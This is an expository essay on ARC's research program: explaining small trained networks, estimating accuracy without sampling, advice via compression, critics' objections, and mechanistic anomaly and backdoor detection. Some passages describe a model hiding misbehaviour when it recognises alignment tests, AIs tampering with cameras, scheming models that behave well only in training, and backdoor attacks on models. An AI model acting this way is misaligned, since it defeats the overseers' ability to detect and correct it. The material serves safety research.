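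The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the weights don't balance exactly. To analyse it, ARC first rescaled each neuron so that its input weight became 1 or −1, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It then divided the plane of possible inputs into regions according to which neurons are on. There are six regions, all wedges that meet at the origin. Within each one the network is linear, and the second position's score minus the first's is

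a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

In four of the wedges only one neuron is on at the end, and the network makes no mistakes. In one of these, x₁ > x₀ > 0 and a₁ > a₀, so the difference is always negative, as it should be.

The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁. Here the network would be perfect only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Suppose a₀ is 1.0005 and a₁ is 1. If x₀ is 1.0000 and x₁ is 1.0003, the difference a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is +0.0002, so the network picks the second position although the first is right.

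The error rate follows from the geometry. Mistakes happen only between the line x₀ = x₁ and the slightly tilted line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. At 45°, changing a line's slope by one part in 2,048 turns it by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens in both wedges, so the slivers add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs favour no direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is

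1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC then counted the surprise in its explanation, charging one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that it had to check.

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size, take 14 bits.
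- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four error-free wedges takes 4 bits.
- The agreement between a₀ and a₁ to one part in 2¹¹ takes 11 bits in each of the other two wedges, or 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. The explanation predicts the accuracy almost exactly, so it leaves practically no further surprise.

ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. The count seems slightly too high, because when only one neuron is on, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one weight in A, which the first 14 bits already cover. Removing the repetition gives 36 bits and doesn't change the conclusion. ARC has no exact figure for the amount of optimisation. The only firm limit on it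 is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32.

Surprise accounting can also show almost no gain from real progress. In the eight-input circuit that ARC used to illustrate the method, noticing a pattern in the NOT gates is a step towards the full explanation. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08, a net gain of less than a tenth of a bit. Adding the matching pattern of AND and OR gates then takes 7 more bits and removes the remaining 91 bits of surprise.

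### Too many regions to check

ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network was close to brute force, because it examined the regions one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. In this network, the first input creates two regions and the second splits each into three. If every later input did the same, a sequence of ten would produce 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. Even one bit per region would add up to almost three times the 13,824 bits that 432 parameters take up at 32 bits each. With 16 neurons instead of two, each input could also split a region into many more than three pieces. Checking every region would take so long that sampling would be more efficient at any reasonable budget.

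The 32-parameter network is already deep enough that ARC did not consider brute force adequate, so ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking similar regions separately. The handmade two-neuron network has a simple symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs only swaps the two neurons, so half of its regions mirror the other half. In a trained network, such a match is only approximate, and treating it as exact introduces some error.

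ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network. They rely on different symmetries and use different amounts of compute, and both roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

### What ARC found in the 432-parameter network

Brute force was no longer an option for the network with 16 neurons and ten inputs, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. It found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Apart from small errors, each new input x changes them as follows:

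- neuron 2 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4);
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

The table shows what happens for the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum always equals the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 alone equals the largest number before the latest input.

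Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input, which is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 at the end of the example. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity with the second-to-last input left out of the maximum. In the example that input is 1.2, so neuron 6 holds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last input.

Calculating the maximum with one input left out is useful for the task. The maximum changes only if the omitted input was the largest, and it then becomes the second-largest number. ARC's handmade version uses 22 neurons to calculate all ten of these maxima, one for each input, and reaches 99% accuracy.

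This explains five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more connections to each other, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. ARC also ignored the approximation errors in its descriptions, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC could not turn this partial description of how the network works into an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

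### An open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks "a major research breakthrough".

Sampling is hard to match here because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. At 95.3% accuracy, 100 runs estimate the accuracy with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce the error to 0.2. A competing method would therefore have to get within 2 points using about 290,000 multiplications, or within 0.2 using 29 million.

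A program that always returned 95.3% would have no error on this one network, so the challenge needs a fairer test. ARC's less demanding option is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, repeat this many times, and average the squared error over the noisy copies. The better but more demanding option is to average over networks trained from different random seeds, and AlgZoo includes five with the same architecture. An estimator designed around neurons 2 and 4 of the original network might do well on noisy copies of it but fail on a network where training had arranged the calculation differently.

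In the discussion of *AlgZoo*, at least two readers tried to interpret the network. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 depend almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that vary with how long ago the largest appeared. This relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the quantities the reader modelled. The reader had not examined the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

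The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network's hidden state follows a spiral as the sequence goes on, and that the angle on the spiral encodes a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps to distinguish the second-largest number from the largest. Keane was asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. In response, Keane worked out which neurons are on at each step. When that pattern is fixed, every step is linear, and all the steps after the later of the two largest numbers combine into a single matrix, which is different for each pair of positions those numbers can occupy.

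Keane wasn't sure this was what ARC had asked for, and it doesn't yet give an estimate. Keane also found that replacing every input except the largest two with zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, which suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes its mistakes. If so, an analysis that follows only the largest two would miss the 4.7% of cases the network gets wrong, which an accuracy estimate has to explain. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge.

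### Proofs about networks that find the largest number

Approximation errors limited an earlier project that ARC funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an understanding of a network into a formal proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

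Each network simply takes a weighted average of the numbers in the sequence, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. Its output is mostly a copy of the number with the most weight. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, for example, 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that the network takes an average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix their numbers. To cover 50, 12, 30, 7, the proof checks sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. Still shorter proofs rely on more of the interpretation, for instance by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for them.

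| Proof | Computation (FLOPs) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The first simplification reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and loses less than 5 percentage points. The next reduces it by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Proofs of similar length guaranteed higher accuracy when their simplifications were closer to what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on standards for interpretability, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means.

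The shortest proofs guarantee so little because they have to cover the case where small errors combine in the worst possible way. If 100 unrelated errors are each +1 or −1, the size of their sum is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it rules out larger sums. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suggested replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

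Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a similar transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. The program represents each quantity inside the network by ten averages, one for each tenth of its distribution, from lowest to highest. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten.

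For the original network, Wu's method estimated the average probability placed on the right answer as 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. On copies with noise added to the weights, its estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. These estimates were much closer than the proofs came, but sampling would reach a typical error of 2.5 points in at most 400 runs. Wu didn't compare his method's efficiency with sampling's. He suspected that the explanation contained too much surprise to qualify as full understanding, though he had not calculated the total.

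Researchers have since tried to write compact proofs for larger models automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. The errors come partly from several features acting on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the activations almost as accurately. The method can give useful guarantees for a single layer, but its guarantees for a whole model are still vacuous.

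### Whether tiny networks are worth the effort

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how neural networks work internally. Its ambitious branch aims to understand a network completely. Shortly before AlgZoo came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim. The team wrote that progress had been disappointing and that complete understanding still seemed far off. It now prefers problems on current models where researchers can measure whether a method helps.

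Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

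The team accepts ambitious work as "one bet among several". But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes toy models from its recommended settings for open-ended exploration, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't occur in larger models. It asks for an especially convincing account of how such projects would help with advanced AI.

ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers understanding the AlgZoo networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* argued earlier that researchers should worry about scale only if they had understood many small circuits and the work wasn't getting any easier. At the time, very few small circuits had been understood.

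*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, adds that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. They may also be able to apply what they learn to future systems that look very different from today's. On this view, patterns found in small models would make the next larger models easier to understand.

One critic replied that no person can hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The critic thought heuristic arguments were more realistic, but had become less optimistic about them because parts of real networks often cancel or compensate for each other. The first objection matters less to ARC because its explanations only have to be usable by a program. ARC regards its manual analysis of AlgZoo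 as a warm-up for developing an algorithm, and says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability" at all. The objection about hidden structure still applies, since the 11 unexplained neurons are a large part of the reason ARC cannot produce an estimate for the 432-parameter network.

ARC's claim that understanding small networks is a prerequisite for understanding large ones is weaker than it looks. A language model might find the second-largest number by a method that is easier to follow, because it has far more neurons. ARC's handmade network is larger than the trained one and easier to understand. Training a very small network may force it to use each neuron for several purposes, so parameter count is an unreliable guide to how hard a network is to understand.

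For researchers trying to make the next few years' models safer, the pragmatic case seems stronger. A simple method has already corrected a misleading audit, while AlgZoo's main challenge still appears unsolved after ten months. But the method worked because researchers already suspected that the model could recognise tests, and could watch its behaviour change when they intervened. ARC wants to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has seen or suspected. A partial explanation is much less useful for this purpose, because the failure could come from the part it leaves out.

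## From random to trained weights: where the structure would have to come from

AlgZoo's networks are hard to explain partly because their weights are trained. The algorithms that beat sampling on half-spaces and wide MLPs work only because the weights are random. Random weights spread complicated relations between neurons evenly in every direction, so an estimator can ignore most of them. Training can instead build up one particular relation and make later neurons depend on it.

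Suppose five neurons each output +1 or −1 equally often, and training has made the fifth equal to the product of the other four. Any four of them are still independent, so every cumulant linking two, three or four different neurons is zero. The cumulant linking all five is 1. A later neuron computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 4),

which is 1 if all five are +1 and 0 otherwise. If the five neurons were independent, its average would be 1/32. The true average is 1/16. If training had made the fifth neuron equal to minus the product, the later neuron would never fire. An estimator that tracks relations among at most four neurons can't tell these three cases apart.

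Tracking every five-way relation is impractical, because a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about eight trillion groups of five. But if the estimator were told which group mattered, it would need to track only one extra number. ARC hopes advice can identify that group.

### Random initialisation as the base case

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, for which the estimator needs no advice. The inductive step would be an algorithm that turns good advice about the current weights into good advice about the weights after the next gradient step. Repeating this step throughout training would produce good advice about the trained network. Updating the advice should take about as long as updating the weights, which is one reason to limit the advice to roughly the size of the network.

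Wu and colleagues connect the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao's "structure versus randomness" dichotomy. The weights would have a random part and a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss. The advice would describe the structured part, and methods for random networks would handle the random part.

The analogy to proof by induction is loose because an estimate, unlike a proof, can lose accuracy at every step. Small errors in the advice might build up over a million updates, much as they do over layers in cumulant propagation. ARC considers its result on wide networks only part of the base case, because it has no method that matches sampling on very deep or very narrow random networks. It has ideas for the inductive step but no working algorithm.

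### A wide network with one trained layer

ARC has made most progress on a network with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the second layer's weights, v. Before the final activation function, the network computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … ,

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron i. The Alignment Research Center wants an estimator that matches sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. This goes well beyond random networks, because an adversary could choose v.

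Cumulant propagation fails here because the low-order cumulants need not be the largest. With enough hidden neurons, training could make f(x) very close to ½(x₁² − 1). This function's second to sixth cumulants are 1/2, 1, 3, 12 and 60, and they keep growing. If the final activation is ReLU, the true average output is 0.242. Treating f as Gaussian gives 0.282. The leading third-order correction is zero, and the leading fourth-order correction lowers the estimate to 0.141, which is further from the true average.

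ARC's alternative is to describe f directly as a polynomial in the inputs, using the Hermite polynomials from the half-space algorithm. The degree-d coefficients form a d-dimensional array, or tensor, which ARC names after the Hebrew letter shin.

A polynomial of degree 2 shows how the tensors determine the cumulants. Let

f(x) = a + b·x + ½(xᵀCx − tr C),

where a is a number, b is a list of n₀ numbers, C is a symmetric n₀ × n₀ matrix, and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Then:

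- the mean is a;
- the variance is b·b + ½ tr(C²);
- the third cumulant is 3bᵀCb + tr(C³).

Each term is a tensor network, which multiplies copies of the tensors and sums over the indices they share. For example, tr(C³) joins three copies of C in a triangle. With an activation function like ReLU, f has terms of arbitrarily high degree, so each cumulant after the mean is an infinite sum of tensor networks.

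The estimator would receive the tensors as advice. A tensor of degree d has n₀^d entries, and the advice can have about as many entries as v has weights. With 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the advice has room for every tensor up to about degree 6. ARC believes that all the tensors the estimator needs will fit if it is competing with fewer than n₁ sampling runs.

ARC also believes that a second algorithm could learn the tensors alongside gradient descent, though it has not given the details. Each tensor entry is a weighted sum of the weights in v, with multipliers that depend only on the first layer, so it changes in a simple way at every gradient step. For the same reason, anyone with enough time could calculate the tensors from the finished weights, so learning them during training saves time here but adds no information.

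The unsolved part is adding up the tensor networks. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator's time budget allows brute force. Otherwise, the estimator must identify which networks are negligible. Suppose C has 100 eigenvalues of size 0.1. Then tr(C²) is 1, but tr(C⁶) is only 0.0001, so the estimator can ignore long loops of C's. If C instead has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are zero, tr(C²) and tr(C⁶) are both 1. ARC proposes to check the operator norm of each intermediate result, which measures how much it can stretch a vector, and to stop the calculation if the norm is small.

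ARC reported substantial partial progress on this problem in late 2025, but does not appear to have published a solution by early December 2026. ARC was unsure whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice, because it would probably be complex.

The approach also depends on the network having far more hidden neurons than inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a tensor of degree 3 has about 170 million distinct entries, so the hidden layer would need to be about that wide. In this setting the advice can list the function's coefficients. In a deep network of ordinary width, such a list would be too long, and the advice would have to describe how the layers produce the function.

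### Advice as a shorter description

ARC's most general idea about advice is that structure makes a network compressible. For example, a layer's 1,000 × 1,000 grid of weights might be the product of two random grids, one 1,000 × 10 and the other 10 × 1,000. An estimator that treated the million weights as independent would badly misjudge how the outputs vary together. But the two smaller grids describe the whole grid with only 20,000 numbers, and the estimator can treat those as random. The layer then becomes two random layers with a bottleneck of ten values between them.

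The Alignment Research Center calls a network efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to the network's size.

1. Find an estimator that works, without advice, on every network that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other network, let the advice π be its compressed form. The estimator checks that π really rebuilds the network, then applies the estimator from step 1 to π.

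If π can't be compressed any further, the estimate should be accurate. The hope is that a method that works on random networks will also work on all incompressible ones, since any structure that made its estimate inaccurate would allow a shorter description.

Without a time limit, a counting argument supports this hope. Suppose a method for random networks fails on one in a trillion settings of the weights. A failing setting can then be identified by its position in the list of failures, which takes about 40 fewer bits than writing out the weights. But recovering the weights from that position would mean testing every possible setting in turn, so the shorter description is useless to an estimator with limited time.

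This is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in time-bounded complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the time-bounded version allows only programs that finish within a set number of steps. In ARC's 2026 account of its research, Mike Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but running it would take as much computation as the original training. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, from a short, slow one to longer, faster ones.

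Complexity alone doesn't distinguish structure from noise. A random string of a million bits has no short description, yet knowing that it is random tells us everything important about it. Sophistication measures only the structured part, and is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a typical member. For the grid above, that program specifies products of two random grids of certain sizes, and the 20,000 numbers are the random remainder. Using such a program as advice would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, because an unusual set of weights would become a typical draw from a more structured distribution.

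ARC no longer thinks the proposal works exactly as first stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose a network first applies a hash function to its stored weights and uses the result as its working weights. Someone tries about a million sets of stored weights and keeps one whose hash begins with 20 zeros. The working weights contain a pattern, but the stored weights look random, and there is no known way to rebuild them quickly from a shorter description. The estimator would treat the network as incompressible and miss the pattern. ARC suggests compressing the output of the one-way function instead, but an estimator would need a way to locate that output within the computation.

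Even a corrected version would leave open how to find the compression. ARC wants the explaining algorithm to run for at most a fixed multiple of the training time, and it is unclear whether that is long enough to find it.

### Why random recurrent networks may be the hard step

If compression works, the remaining task is to estimate how random networks behave in an architecture flexible enough to express any compressed description. Recurrent networks are a natural choice because they are Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation. A structured network could then be compressed into another, smaller recurrent network whose weights look random. ARC thinks an algorithm for random recurrent networks might therefore be major progress towards the whole matching sampling principle.

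It also expects this to be much harder than the problem for random MLPs. Each layer of an MLP has new random weights that are independent of everything before it. A recurrent network multiplies by the same weights at every step, so the values it multiplies already depend on those weights. For example, with one weight per layer or step, the product of ten independent standard Gaussians averages 0, but the tenth power of one standard Gaussian averages 945.

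Reusing the same weights also makes interesting structure much more likely to appear by chance, so an estimator for random recurrent networks might have to find some structure without advice. AlgZoo's recurrent networks combine this difficulty with the effects of training.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

No efficient method could find structure in every network from its finished weights alone if, as most cryptographers believe, programs can be scrambled beyond analysis. The technique is called indistinguishability obfuscation, because an efficient observer cannot tell apart the scrambled versions of any two programs with the same size and outputs.

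Scrambling would hurt a mechanistic estimator more than it would hurt sampling. If a scrambled network returned 1 on every input, sampling would quickly find the right average, but a mechanistic estimator could match it only if somebody supplied, as advice, the reason the network always returns 1.

An observer who watched the network being built might be able to supply that advice. In ARC's plan, whenever the model learns something, the explaining algorithm adds the same thing to the advice. In Winer's example, a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the model's plan for causing harm relied on this fact, the advice would include it too, and the estimated chance of catastrophe would rise. Wu and colleagues also think that handling trained or adversarially chosen MLPs will probably require access to the process that selected the weights.

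The argument from cryptography rules out a method that works for every possible network, but not necessarily one that works for the networks developers train, because ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything. A complete record of training determines the final weights, just as AlphaZero's short program does, but the explaining algorithm still has to recognise the structure in that record and express it in a form the estimator can use.

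Watching is also difficult in practice because it has to begin at the start of training, and a company might prefer to keep improving a base model it trained years earlier. Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

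Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical that its plans would work. ARC no longer holds the view that prompted his objection about brute facts, since it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. His other main objection was about capacity allocation, or how to divide an explaining algorithm's limited budget among the things it could explain.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them. But an algorithm rewarded for finding such connections might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people. Restricting the algorithm to what "the AI itself knows" might not help, because Matolcsi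 doubted that this phrase could have a precise meaning.

One reply in 2025 was that training faces the same problem. By reducing the loss, gradient descent determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from general rules. An explaining algorithm with the right loss function might do the same. Matolcsi answered that training only has to produce a model that performs well. The explanation also has to reveal scheming, even if the scheming does nothing to explain the model's performance, and leave out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

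In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano said that ARC no longer needs to solve the problem of capacity allocation for computational systems. The advice would cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by running for longer. Capacity allocation still matters in deciding which facts about the outside world to record. ARC plans to learn whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, assuming that these include everything the model could have learned about its environment.

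This answers the objection by making the task larger. ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a network matter, but must now capture all the learned structure in a model that may have a trillion parameters. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but argues that the later steps have become more plausible.

Matolcsi also asked how an explanation would deal with things outside the model. If an AI uses a Python interpreter or searches the internet, its success depends on facts that are not in its weights. Christiano answered that the explanation would include learned facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns correct results.

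Other people and AI systems are harder to treat in this way. We can explain why there is food in a shop by saying that competent staff want the shelves to be full. But suppose an AI is guarding a diamond that looks safe on camera. We could say that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, but that explains the picture equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras. If the AI delegates the job to a new AI it designed, the same uncertainty applies to the new one. Christiano agreed, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee the alignment of AI systems built by other AI systems.

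A further objection comes from the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. Matolcsi thought it awkward that ARC's agenda required the conjecture either to be false or to have a simple explanation that nobody had found.

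Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. This seems not to have changed much by 2026, when Winer wrote that many of ARC's ideas about structure were half-baked because ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example. The trained two-layer network may eventually provide one, but only in a setting where the advice can list the function's coefficients.

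In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to a separate claim, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. His main evidence for this second claim is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and explained them by hand too. If gradient descent can find more complicated patterns, perhaps it can also find their explanations.

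This evidence is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians mostly notice simple patterns, which may be unusually easy to explain. Gradient descent selects weights that reduce the loss, whether or not anyone could explain them efficiently.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi put the chance of success at practically zero, but said he would become more hopeful if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different tasks. So far, ARC has more or less fully explained only very small networks, largely by hand.

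## Detecting anomalies and backdoors in simple model classes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposed safeguard against models that fool the catastrophe detector. It looks for normal outputs with unusual causes. Researchers have studied a version of this task mathematically for model classes such as decision trees and circuits. They have also trained language models to behave abnormally in known circumstances and tested detectors on them.

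### The guarded diamond

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Cameras watch the diamond, and a model accurately predicts what they will show over the next hour. It may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

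The proposal has two steps.

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe, and find an explanation π of why the model so often predicts this picture.
2. When the model predicts the same picture on a new input, test whether π still accounts for the prediction.

Suppose π is that the cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so π no longer applies.

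This method looks for unusual processing, which can happen on an ordinary input, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC hoped it would also catch deceptive alignment. Mark Xu, then at ARC, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he wanted some guarantee that a system uses the same kinds of reasoning on new inputs as it did in training. This may not expose a scheming model, since one could say that such a model behaves well in training and badly later for the same reason, which is that it always does whatever serves its aims.

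A real explanation would combine many reasons, and some of them might be bad. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the training data because nobody tried to steal it (97% of cases), because a lock stopped the thief (2.9%), or because of tampering that nobody noticed (0.1%). The researchers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 0.2% of cases. They therefore treat any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of cases as plausibly good. Every such set must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. The detector flags a new input if some plausibly good set fails to account for it, so it flags tampering but not cases where the lock stopped a thief.

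The same rule can flag harmless events. If a guard dog had stopped the thief in 0.05% of cases, the detector would flag the dog too. If the training data contained no robberies, the detector might be as likely to flag any successful defence as it is to flag tampering. In the forum discussion of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, one reader objected that in important cases people typically want an outcome to come about for unusual reasons, as when they ask an AI for a new cancer cure.

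To fix this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a quiet night or a clever defence, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore check whether the sensors still agree because the diamond is there. ARC mostly put this idea on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is. For deceptive alignment, it thought false alarms might be acceptable, because people could review the flagged cases.

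### A game between attacker and defender

Backdoors make a cleaner test because whoever plants one knows which inputs trigger it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a game with a fixed class of functions, which take n bits and return 0 or 1, and a fixed small number ε.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and a function f from the class.
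2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting f or rejecting f*.

The defender knows ε and sees the input and a complete description of the function. It can also sample inputs from D and see the function's outputs on them, but it never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

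The defender only has to judge one input, which is much easier than finding a backdoor without being shown an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors without such an input.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, or defence can become impossible even for very simple classes. One example is the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that returns 1 only on x* and an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input and an unrelated random input to judge, so no strategy could beat guessing.

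### Defence with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label those inputs with 0s and 1s in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, functions that return 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1. They can label a single number either way, but they can't give 1 to the lower of two numbers and 0 to the higher.

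Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if ε is far below 1/d, and can do no better than guess if ε is far enough above it.

The attacker can do this well by choosing d inputs that the class shatters, making them equally likely, and letting f label them at random. If ε is 1/d, the attacker can change the label of x* alone. Both f and f* are then random labellings, so the defender cannot tell which one it has been given. For a smaller ε, the attacker can give all but one of the inputs a probability of ε each and the last one the remaining probability. The attack then works only if x* is one of the rare inputs, which happens with probability about dε.

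The defender's strategy is to relearn the function from examples.

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the function's outputs on them.
2. From these examples alone, predict the output on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with new examples many times, and reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

Suppose the defender has received f* and x*. Since f and f* rarely disagree, on average at least four batches in five contain no input on which they differ. f would label the examples in such a batch the same way, so a good learning rule will usually predict f(x*), which is the opposite of what f* returns. The best rule for m − 1 examples is wrong with probability at most d/m. Adding up the possible errors shows that the defender fails with probability at most about 15dε. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this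 bound is about 0.15%.

This learning rule can take exponential time. But if a class has a polynomial-time learning algorithm, the same strategy gives a polynomial-time defence for sufficiently small ε.

Some function classes are easy to defend and hard to learn. Suppose each function looks random but has one stored exception, an input for which its description lists the output. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently from examples, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

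### Decision trees and circuits

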